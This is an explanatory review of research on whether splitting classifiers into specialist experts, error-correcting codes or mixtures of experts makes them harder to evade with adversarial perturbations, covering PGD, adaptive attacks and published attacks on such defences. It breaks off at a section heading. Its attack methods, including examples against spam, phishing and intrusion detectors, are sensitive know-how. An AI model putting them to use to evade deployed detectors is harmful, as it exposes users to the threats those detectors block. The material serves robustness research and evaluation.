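# Does splitting a classifier into specialised experts make it harder to evade?

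## How a classifier is split and how evasion is measured

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a sound recording, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They use the input and a large set of numbers called parameters to compute a score for every label, then output the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels.

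An engineer can build a classifier as one global model, trained on all the data and used for every input, or as several local models, also called experts, that each handle part of the job. People split classifiers to save computation, to speed up training or because the data are stored in different places. Some also hope that a split classifier will be harder to evade, meaning harder to fool on purpose. Whether it is depends a good deal on how the classifier is split and how evasion is measured.

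### Evasion and robust accuracy

Evasion means fooling a trained classifier during use, without altering its training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Evasion also happens outside the laboratory. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that combined several models. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that its image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

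Most research studies adversarial perturbations, a narrower problem than evasion in general and easier to measure. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, expressed as a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a limit. For images, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the attacker may shift each value by up to eight steps, which people rarely notice.

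Small changes to each pixel can be enough to flip a linear classifier's output. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 100 pixel values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the products. It outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "other" if it is below. Given a photograph that scores +0.2, the attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0031, but together the 100 changes lower it by 0.31, to −0.11, and the output flips to "other". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.03.

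*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε, the attacker can move the total by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs for a fixed budget. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with the weights above, the same budget of 8/255 would move the total by 9.6. The paper also reports the attack on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, which is a generous budget, though people can still read the digits.

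Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Standard accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack. An input counts as safe if the attack finds no perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it, though a better attack might find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

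In a neural network the best direction changes as the input moves, so attackers work in steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a benchmark for all attacks that rely on gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats a single update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

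Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attack uses only its sign, which gives the direction to move each pixel, as in the linear example. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the limit. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and often run the procedure several times. The procedure is also used for defence, in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the training examples and trained the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial training with a one-step attack.

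PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or a network so confident that the gradient of its loss shrinks to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to deal with this. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. When they retested more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than published in nearly every case, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

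### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A transfer attacker needs less knowledge of the target, because they compute the perturbation on a different model, often a substitute trained for the purpose, and then use it against the target. A model's accuracy can differ widely between the two attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against white-box PGD and 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

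Whether an attack is adaptive depends on its design as well as its access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and respecting only the agreed limits. Ordinary PGD with full access to a split classifier is a white-box attack, but it may not be adaptive, because nobody has adjusted it to how the parts work together. AutoAttack is a fixed recipe, so it is not adaptive either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

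### Where to cut

The most obvious way to split a classifier is by class. In *Global Multiclass Classification and Dataset Construction via Heterogeneous Local Experts* (Ahn, Özgür and Pilanci, 2020), each local classifier learns only some of the labels. The smallest case is the older one-versus-one method, which trains a separate classifier for every pair of classes, or 45 classifiers for ten classes. Classes can also form a tree. One CIFAR-10 design in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) first separates animals from objects, then uses another model to assign the specific class.

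A designer can instead divide the inputs regardless of class. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues built a system to recognise four vowels from two frequencies measured in each recording. On a plot of those frequencies, the vowels form two pairs in different regions, and the vowels within each pair overlap. Different experts came to handle different regions.

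A classifier can also be split by the source of its input, such as the user or data holder. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested a related system on ten vowels and gave the speaker's identity to the component that chose the expert. In a typical run, one expert received 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several. Today the data holders are more likely to be hospitals or companies that keep their data separate. In federated learning, they train a model jointly by sending updates to a server. If each holder then tunes a copy on its own data, the result is one local model per holder.

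A classifier can also be split within a single network. Networks process an input in a series of layers, and a designer can replace one layer with several alternatives and a small component that selects among them for each input. *Robust Experts* (2025) studies image networks with such layers.

Some systems divide the work by type of perturbation. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes can leave a network weak against ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes, so Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, give their system experts suited to different norms and one suited to clean inputs. (They also split by layer, since only the layers that matter most for robustness get separate experts.)

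Finally, a pipeline splits the work into stages. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes a common design in which a detector finds and crops the sign in a camera image, and a classifier then names it. A cascade is a pipeline that can stop early. In the version that *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines, a small model answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the input to a large model. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a stricter rule, under which later classifiers receive only the inputs that earlier ones cannot certify, meaning that no proof rules out a successful perturbation within the budget.

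### Voting and routing

In voting, every expert classifies every input, and a fixed rule, such as a majority or an average, combines their outputs into one answer. When each expert is trained on only some of the classes, most of the voters have not been trained on the input's true class. A classifier for 3s and 7s that receives a 5 must still answer 3 or 7. Ahn and colleagues trained 62 networks on different subsets of the ten digits and found that such networks often give extremely confident answers on digits outside their training subset.

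The vote can still pick the true class. Of the 45 one-versus-one classifiers for ten classes, nine were trained on the true class, and if all nine are right, it gets nine votes. Any other class also appears in nine pairs, but it loses the pair it shares with the true class, so it gets at most eight votes, and the true class may win by only one.

In routing, a component called the router (or gate) decides which experts process an input and how much each counts. The result is a mixture of experts, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, write as

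F(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and aᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. The weights are not negative and add up to one. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and two experts, which put the probability of "cat" at 0.8 and 0.3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the mixture's figure is 0.65, so it answers "cat". Now suppose a perturbation leaves both experts' outputs alone but shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The figure drops to 0.40 and the answer becomes "dog", although neither expert has changed its output.

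Hard routing runs only the expert with the highest weight (top-1 routing) or the few with the highest weights, which saves computation. The output can jump when a tiny change to the input changes which experts run. Gradients don't capture this jump, so they can point an attack such as PGD in the wrong direction.

An ordinary ensemble also combines several models, but each member usually learns the whole task, and the rule for combining them is the same for every input. In a mixture, the weights depend on the input, even when the router gives every expert some weight. An attacker can therefore try to change the weights as well as the experts' outputs.

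The idea goes back to Jacobs and colleagues, who say it was first presented at a summer school in 1988. They wanted to stop the subtasks of a single network from interfering with one another during training. Earlier systems had compared the correct output with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the error left by the others. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the correct output separately and weighted the errors by the router's output. An expert that did better than average on an example then gained weight on that example, which pushed the experts to specialise. They called the experts local because changing one expert's parameters did not affect the others, and each expert would often cover only a small region of the inputs.

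Their results did not concern attacks. The mixtures and single networks all labelled 90% of the test vowels correctly, though the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the training data. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with practically no weight, so the number of experts in a design can be quite a poor guide to how many are used.

### Harder to evade than what?

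Whether a split classifier is found to be harder to evade can depend on the model it is compared with, partly because the two may differ in size. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean inputs, so a larger system may look robust simply because it is larger. Size can also distort comparisons of ordinary accuracy. In one of Nowlan and Hinton's tests on new speakers, a mixture of experts had an error rate of 12.8% and a single network 16.2%, but the mixture had started with almost 3,600 parameters and the network with just over 1,200. Many experts dropped out during training, so the effective gap in size was smaller. Jacobs and colleagues had kept the parameter counts roughly equal.

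A mixture with hard routing cannot match a dense model, which applies all its parameters to every input, in both parameter count and computation. For example, a mixture that stores eight experts and runs one per input has about eight times the parameters of a dense model that does the same computation, and does about an eighth of the computation of a dense model with the same number of parameters. Comparing models at equal computation is useful to someone with a fixed computing budget, but comparing them at equal parameters better tests whether splitting has an effect beyond that of size.

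A fair comparison gives the split system and the global model the same total data, because a specialist in two classes or one hospital's patients learns from only a fraction of what the global model sees. It also uses the same kind of training for both. A mixture with adversarial training will probably be harder to evade than a dense model without it, but that result wouldn't show whether splitting helped.

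Whether splitting helps may depend on what the attacker has access to. An attacker who holds one hospital's local model and wants to fool another hospital's has to rely on transfer, and splitting might make that harder even if it doesn't help against someone who holds every parameter. The most demanding test compares split and unsplit systems with the same data, training and budget, and either equal computation or equal parameters. To pass, the split system must keep a higher robust accuracy against a white-box attacker who has adapted the attack to every expert and to the router or voting rule. A gain against weaker attackers can still be worth having, as long as researchers specify which attackers they mean.

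## The case for class specialists that must agree

When an attack fools an image classifier, the wrong answers tend to fall on a few classes. Attacked photographs of cats might be classified mostly as dogs or frogs, for example, and almost never as ships. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, built a defence on this pattern by training networks on different subsets of the classes. They expected the networks to disagree on perturbed inputs, because a perturbation that pushes one network towards the wrong class can't have the same effect on a network that never learned that class. When the networks disagree, the system can refuse to answer. On clean inputs they should agree, since each network is accurate on the classes it was trained on.

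Abbasi and Gagné counted a refusal as a success for the defence, so their figures are more lenient than robust accuracy.

### Twenty specialists and a generalist

Abbasi and Gagné perturbed 5,000 training images, 500 from each of ten classes, with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues to find out which classes an attack confuses. They recorded the wrong answers in a confusion matrix, a table with one row per true class that shows how often the classifier chose each of the other classes instead.

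Each row yields two subsets of classes. The first contains the most common wrong answers, added in order of frequency until they cover at least 80% of the errors. The second contains all the other classes, including the true one. Suppose that 85% of attacked 4s are classified as 7, 8 or 9. One specialist then learns only 7, 8 and 9, and another learns the digits from 0 to 6, so it can recognise a 4 but cannot output "9".

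Ten rows give 20 specialists. Abbasi and Gagné added a generalist trained on all ten classes and called the design "specialists+1". Each class belongs to exactly one of the two subsets from each row, so 11 of the 21 networks are trained on it, ten specialists and the generalist.

All 21 networks vote on every input. If a class gets all 11 of its possible votes, the system averages the probabilities from those 11 networks and usually answers with high confidence. If no class does, the system averages all 21, which lowers the confidence. It rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.5. Abbasi and Gagné decided against letting the generalist choose the specialists, because an attack that fools the generalist would then also make it choose the wrong specialists.

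A follow-up paper, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020), explains why 0.5 is a natural threshold. It proves that without a unanimous class, the confidence of an ensemble of M networks stays below 0.5 + 1/(2M), or about 0.52 for 21 networks. Counting whole votes gives a slightly tighter limit of about 0.48, because a class without the 11 votes needed for unanimity has at most 10 of the 21. Both limits assume that each network puts nearly all its probability on a single class. A network that splits its probability between two classes also adds some to the one it doesn't vote for, so an attacker could in principle exceed these limits without unanimity.

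The 2017 tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Abbasi and Gagné used three attacks to compute perturbations on a separate network, then tried them on the specialists, a single network and an ensemble of five generalists. The specialists' confidence was below 0.5 on most of the attacked inputs they mislabelled, so rejecting inputs below that threshold removed many more errors than it did for the other two systems. Without rejection, two of the three attacks still often fooled each system. The specialists' confidence also fell on some clean CIFAR-10 images.

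In a similar test in the follow-up, using the one-step attack on MNIST, the specialists mislabelled 18.6% of the perturbed inputs without rejecting them, compared with 24.0% for five generalists and 48.2% for a single network. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 25.7% for the specialists, 36.6% for the generalists and 59.4% for the single network, but the specialists also wrongly rejected or mislabelled 21.3% of clean images, compared with 12.1% for the single network. These are all transfer attacks. There were also 21 specialist networks and only five generalists, so some of the advantage may come from size.

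### Why full access was supposed to be hard to exploit

Abbasi and colleagues argued that the design would also hinder a white-box attacker. An attacker who follows the gradient of the ensemble's loss for the true class k follows

∇L = −(1/h̄ₖ) · (1/|Hₖ|) · Σ ∇hₖⁱ

where Hₖ is the set of networks currently voting for k, hₖⁱ is the probability that network i gives to k, and h̄ₖ is the average of those probabilities. The networks in Hₖ have learned different alternatives to k, so their gradients probably point towards different wrong classes. A step along the average then scatters the votes. Once unanimity breaks, the system averages all 21 networks, whose gradients vary even more, and a new unanimous class becomes harder to reach.

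In their white-box tests, an attack counted as a success only if it produced a wrong answer with confidence above the system's threshold. Against the specialists, an attack of ten small steps succeeded on 13.6% of MNIST images and 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images. Against five generalists it succeeded on 48.6% and 45.8%, and against a single network on 66.8% and 93.9%. No attack in these tests took more than ten steps, and none used a loss function designed for the voting rule.

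The paper's further argument about transfer attacks is weaker than it sounds, because the voting rule lets an attack succeed without changing every specialist's vote. The paper argues that at least one of the specialists trained on the true class was not trained on the attacker's likely target, so no attack can turn all of them to that target. But in the example above, the specialist for the digits 0 to 6 can keep voting "4" while all 11 networks trained on 9 vote "9", and the system then answers "9" with high confidence.

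### An attack that makes the specialists agree

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already attacked the original design in this way. They picked a random target class y\* for each image and searched for the perturbed image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), y\*)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, the penalty J shrinks as the output of network Fⱼ moves towards the target. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The sum covers the generalist and every specialist whose classes include y\*. It leaves out the other specialists because their votes can't prevent a unanimous result.

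He and colleagues drew 100 MNIST test images, discarded any that the system already misclassified, and attacked the rest. The attack succeeded on all of them. In each case every applicable network voted for the target, which gives the highest possible confidence, so no confidence threshold could have detected the attack. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 2.50, which is 81.2% larger than for a single classifier and equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not attack the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to be confident even on clean images.

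This result can be seen as a partial success for the specialists, since evading them took larger changes to the image even without adversarial training. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget between the two averages, they would probably have withstood attacks that beat the single network. The 81.2% increase may overstate the gain, though. The baseline of 1.38 matches a figure that seems to come from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. The attack on the specialists had to reach a randomly chosen class, which usually takes a larger change. The closer comparison is probably with the 33 images whose target happened to be a class often confused with the true one, which is the kind of confusion the specialists were built to catch. The average for those images was 1.86, about 35% above the baseline.

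He and colleagues judged the result a failure, and I think they were right by the design's own standard. The specialists were supposed to expose attacks by disagreeing, but they agreed on every one. He and colleagues still considered the perturbations small enough to be imperceptible.

The 2020 follow-up cites this attack but doesn't show that the defence withstands it. Abbasi and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits, computed targeted perturbations on a second ensemble of specialists, and tested them on their original ensemble. It rejected 74% of the perturbed digits, and some of those it accepted had changed enough to mislead a person. This is useful evidence about an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters. The attack by He and colleagues assumed knowledge of both, and the follow-up never ran it with that access.

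He and colleagues also attacked two other defences that combine weak parts. One of them, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the input if the outputs differ too much. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. On MNIST it needed an average perturbation of 4.76, against 3.86 for colour reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 it needed less for the combination (0.601) than for colour reduction alone (0.945).

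The other defence joined three separately published detectors of perturbed images, and flagged an input if any one of them did. The first detector examines the image, the second examines the classifier's inner layers, and the third estimates how typical the activity in its last hidden layer is. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18. He and colleagues also measured how often a perturbation made to evade one detector evaded the others:

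| Made to evade | Evades image detector | Evades inner-layer detector | Evades last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The last-layer detector added little, since almost anything that evaded either of the others evaded it too. Only about half of the perturbations transferred between the other two. He and colleagues suggest that transfer partly explains why combining the detectors helped so little. However, an attacker with full access doesn't depend on transfer and can target all three detectors at once.

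### Codes that tolerate some wrong votes

Error-correcting output codes split a task by class more finely, and they don't need unanimity. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced them in the 1990s as a general method for problems with many classes. Each class gets a codeword, a string of bits, and each binary classifier learns to predict one bit. The system answers with the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, the answer stays correct with up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits. With 16 bits and d = 8, the system can correct three wrong bits, so an attacker has to flip at least four.

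Verma and Swami proposed such codes in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to shrink the attack surface, the set of components and decisions an attacker can exploit. A large enough change to one class's score can flip an ordinary network's answer, but with a code the attacker has to change several outputs together, and fewer combinations of changes lead to a confident mistake. They also divided the bits among four networks with no shared parameters, so that one perturbation would be less likely to flip many bits.

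Their results on CIFAR-10 looked strong. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, a single network with a 16-bit code kept 9.9% accuracy, while four networks that split the same code between them kept 51.5%. Longer codes of 32 and 64 bits raised this to 57.4% and 60.1%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had far more parameters, kept 47.0% in the same test.

Such figures can also occur when the attack fails because the gradients are unusable. Verma and Swami argued against this explanation because accuracy dropped towards zero as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues, who included the design among their thirteen targets, drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey. No classifier can recognise a digit in a plain grey square, so the attack must have missed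 perturbations that would have worked.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the calculations that turned the networks' outputs into a loss. These included several logarithms and exponentials in a row, whose rounding errors made the gradients unreliable. They removed the troublesome steps and attacked the raw outputs, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points each, and kept any perturbation that worked at any step of the attack. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57.4% that Verma and Swami had reported.

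### What independent networks add

That result left open whether a more thorough split would do better. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023), the latter a co-author of both specialists papers, gave every bit its own network and tested the system with several adapted versions of PGD. Under the strongest ℓ∞ attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.4% with 16 separate networks, but 1.4% when groups of four bits shared most of their layers. An ordinary ensemble of 16 networks, each trained on all ten classes, had almost no accuracy left.

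This is the best evidence for class splitting in this line of research, because the ordinary ensemble had the same number of networks and nearly the same design. *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design* also supports class splitting.

In that 2020 paper, 20 separately trained binary networks kept some accuracy under PGD, while a system of the same size and layout, trained as one classifier, did not. So size alone can't explain the difference.

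The 26.4% figure may still be too high. Plain PGD left the 16 networks at 41.1% accuracy, and keeping any perturbation that worked during the attack, instead of only the last one, lowered that to 26.4%. Since such a small change strengthened the attack so much, further changes may well strengthen it more. Philippon and Gagné did not try a gradient-free attack. Longer codes didn't help, as accuracy under the strongest ℓ∞ attack was 25.0% with 32 independent networks and 23.6% with 64, perhaps because the additional binary tasks resembled one another more.

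Adversarial training made a larger difference. Philippon and Gagné trained each of the 16 networks on perturbations computed against that network alone, which raised accuracy under attack to 41.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.8% to 80.7%. Training all of them on perturbations computed against the whole ensemble gave only 34.2% under attack. Their explanation is that an attack on the ensemble needs to fool only four of the 16 networks, so the others learn from perturbations not aimed at them. They didn't report results for an adversarially trained single network of the same design, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the split still helped after adversarial training.

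*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) does make such a comparison and reports a gain of about 18 percentage points over adversarial training alone. It also reports up to 17.4 points more than Verma and Swami's design on CIFAR-10, but under well-known attacks of the kind that had overestimated that design's robustness.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

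Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2023, and newer tests have done little to strengthen the case. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let a network learn its own codewords from the data. Their best version kept 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, against 0% for a standard network. On a traffic-sign dataset it kept 13.0% against 1.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 57.9%, compared with 92% for the standard network. They used no adaptive attack and did not state the attack budget. One shared network also produced all the bits, and Philippon and Gagné found that accuracy under attack falls as more bits share the same layers.

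In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that divides the classes among specialists but doesn't have them vote. One network assigns a photograph to one of eight groups, such as birds or vehicles, and a specialist for that group then names the exact class. PGD changed the group for every image tested. When it had to keep the group the same and change only the specialist's answer, it succeeded on 95.7% of images, and the largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.35% of the image's highest value. None of these networks had adversarial training, and without a single-network baseline the test can't show whether the split made evasion easier or harder.

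Two studies from September 2026 tested voting among detectors that all learn the same task. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), ensembles of network intrusion detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on a test set that included transferred attacks, lower than some of their members scored individually. The paper attributes this to weaknesses the members shared.

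*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared voting rules for spam filters. Requiring all or most filters to agree before blocking a message weakened the defence, and a minority rule, under which a few votes are enough to flag a message, worked best. This is consistent with the design of specialists that must agree, because Abbasi and Gagné required agreement before accepting an input, so a single dissenting specialist could flag it. If spam filters must all agree before blocking a message, an attacker can get through by fooling just one of them.

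## The case for mixtures of experts that react less to small changes

A classifier is harder to evade if its scores change slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of change in a model's output to change in its input. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 0.3 higher than any other class for some photograph, and the Lipschitz constant of that lead is 2. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.15 can change the answer. If the constant were 1, the attacker would need a perturbation of at least 0.3.

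Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* that a mixture of experts can limit how much an attack changes its outputs, whereas class specialists that must agree are supposed to expose an attack after their outputs have changed. The paper's argument builds on a theorem about model size.

### A floor on sensitivity

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with few parameters can't both fit noisy data closely and react little to small changes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant L of a model that fits the data more closely than the noise should allow is at least

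L ≳ √(n·d / p)

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input and p is the number of parameters. Quadrupling the parameters halves this floor. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but fitting them with an L that stays small takes about n·d.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If we choose the function before drawing the data, it is very unlikely to be close to +1 on half of the examples and close to −1 on the other half. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−n·d/L²). A family of models with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − n·d/L²). That chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(n·d/p).

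The theorem assumes parameters of moderate size and inputs on which smooth functions stay close to their average, a property known as isoperimetry. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on parameter size for common two-layer networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers whose output jumps. This extension matters for hard routing because a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. They showed that the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer must also be small unless the model has far more parameters than training examples.

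A large model can still be much more sensitive than the floor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites earlier work on random-feature models, which stay sensitive however many parameters they have. The law also concerns how well a model fits its training data, while robust accuracy concerns new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves part of it: a model that fits noisy labels this closely and has a small enough L must have a higher error under attack on new data than on its training data. So a low Lipschitz constant helps, but it doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy.

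Bubeck and Sellke also suggested that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this estimate highly speculative. The networks people were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion.

The law depends on a model's number of parameters, regardless of how much computation it uses, so Puigcerver and colleagues asked whether hard routing, which adds parameters with little extra computation, would also make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

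### Two sources of sensitivity in a mixture

Their theory covers smooth mixtures, in which every expert runs on every input and the router only sets the weights. The router has a vector sᵢ for each expert and gives expert i the weight

aᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ·x)

so an expert gains weight as the input lines up with its vector. If Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, the constant of the whole mixture satisfies

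L ≤ maxᵢ Lᵢ + maxₓ ‖ Σᵢ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) (sᵢ − s̄(x)) ‖

where s̄(x) is the weighted average of the router's vectors. The first term is the sensitivity of the most sensitive expert. The second comes from the router, and measures how fast the mixture's output changes when the weights shift and the experts' own outputs stay the same. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, a perturbation flipped the answer purely by shifting the weights, so only this second term was at work.

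With two experts the router term simplifies to a₁·a₂·|f₁ − f₂|·‖s₁ − s₂‖. It is largest when the router splits the input evenly, where it equals

¼ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Suppose the router's two vectors are 10 apart and it weights the experts equally. If the experts output 0.9 and 0.1, the term is ¼ × 0.8 × 10 = 2, which could easily exceed the sensitivity of the experts themselves. If they output 0.9 and 0.85, the term is only 0.125. If the router instead gives one expert 99% of the weight, a₁·a₂ falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, so even a large disagreement between the experts adds little sensitivity.

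A mixture can therefore keep the router term small in two ways. The router can give nearly all the weight to one expert, or the experts can give similar outputs wherever the router splits the weight more evenly. But to strongly favour one expert on most inputs, the router needs vectors that are far apart, which makes the term larger on any inputs that still fall near an even split. In the extreme case, hard routing, the output jumps at the boundary between experts unless their outputs are identical there.

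### When experts are less sensitive than a dense model

The first term can favour a mixture if each expert has an easier task than a dense model would. To show when this happens, Puigcerver and colleagues study a much simpler problem in which every model is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector. They also fix in advance which expert handles each example, which removes the router term. Each model uses the weight vector that minimises its squared error, or the shortest one if several do equally well.

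Suppose a classifier is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. A dense linear model needs the weight vector (1, 1) to fit both, which has length √2, or about 1.41. If each input has its own expert, the first expert learns (1, 0) and the second learns (0, 1), each with length 1. Both systems fit the data perfectly, but an input change of size 0.1 can move the dense model's output by 0.141 and an expert's by only 0.1. The dense model is more sensitive because it contains the weights for both inputs, and an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

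The same reasoning works for E experts whose data lie in directions at right angles to one another. The dense model's weight vector is then the sum of the experts' vectors, and by Pythagoras its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. If the experts' vectors are equally long, each expert's Lipschitz constant is 1/√E times the dense model's. With 32 experts, the dense model would be about 5.7 times as sensitive as each expert. The difference is smaller when the lengths are unequal. For example, if two experts have weight vectors of lengths 3 and 4, the dense model's has length 5, which is only 1.25 times the longer one.

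The theorem also covers data that are only roughly at right angles. It subtracts one correction for how far each expert's data stray from its own set of directions and another for how much the experts' data overlap, so the guaranteed advantage shrinks as either grows. In the ideal case, the gain matches what Bubeck and Sellke's law allows. A dense linear model has d parameters, so its floor is about √n, while E linear experts have E·d parameters and a floor of about √(n/E).

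Splitting can also make a model more sensitive. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), again both with target 1. Any weight that raises the dense model's output on one input lowers it on the other, so the best compromise is the weight vector (0, 0), with length 0. The two experts learn (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with length 1. Puigcerver and colleagues use this case to show that experts can be more sensitive than a dense model. But the dense model is insensitive only because it outputs 0 for every input, so it fits neither point, while the experts fit both. Comparing sensitivities is informative only when the models fit the data about equally well. The dense model fits badly here because the models can't add a constant to their output. If they could, it could output 1 everywhere and fit both points with zero sensitivity.

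An appendix gives another condition that doesn't require right angles, under which experts are less sensitive if the relationships they have to learn differ enough. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds because, if every expert's inputs are spread across the directions in the same way, the dense model's weights are a weighted average of the experts' weights (leaving noise aside). The dense model's weight vector then can't be longer than the longest expert weight vector.

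The biggest gap in the theory is probably that it assumes fixed routing, while a real attacker may be able to push an input to a different expert. In the first example, suppose a hard router picks the first expert whenever the first coordinate is larger. The output is then the larger of the two coordinates, which never jumps and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Now suppose the router picks the first expert only when the first coordinate is larger by at least 0.5. Both training inputs still go to the right experts, but near (0.75, 0.25) a tiny change can make the output jump between 0.75 and 0.25. The theorem does not distinguish between these two systems, and it does not cover nonlinear experts. The smooth mixtures in the two-term bound also run every expert, so they don't save computation.

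### Tests on ImageNet and JFT-300M

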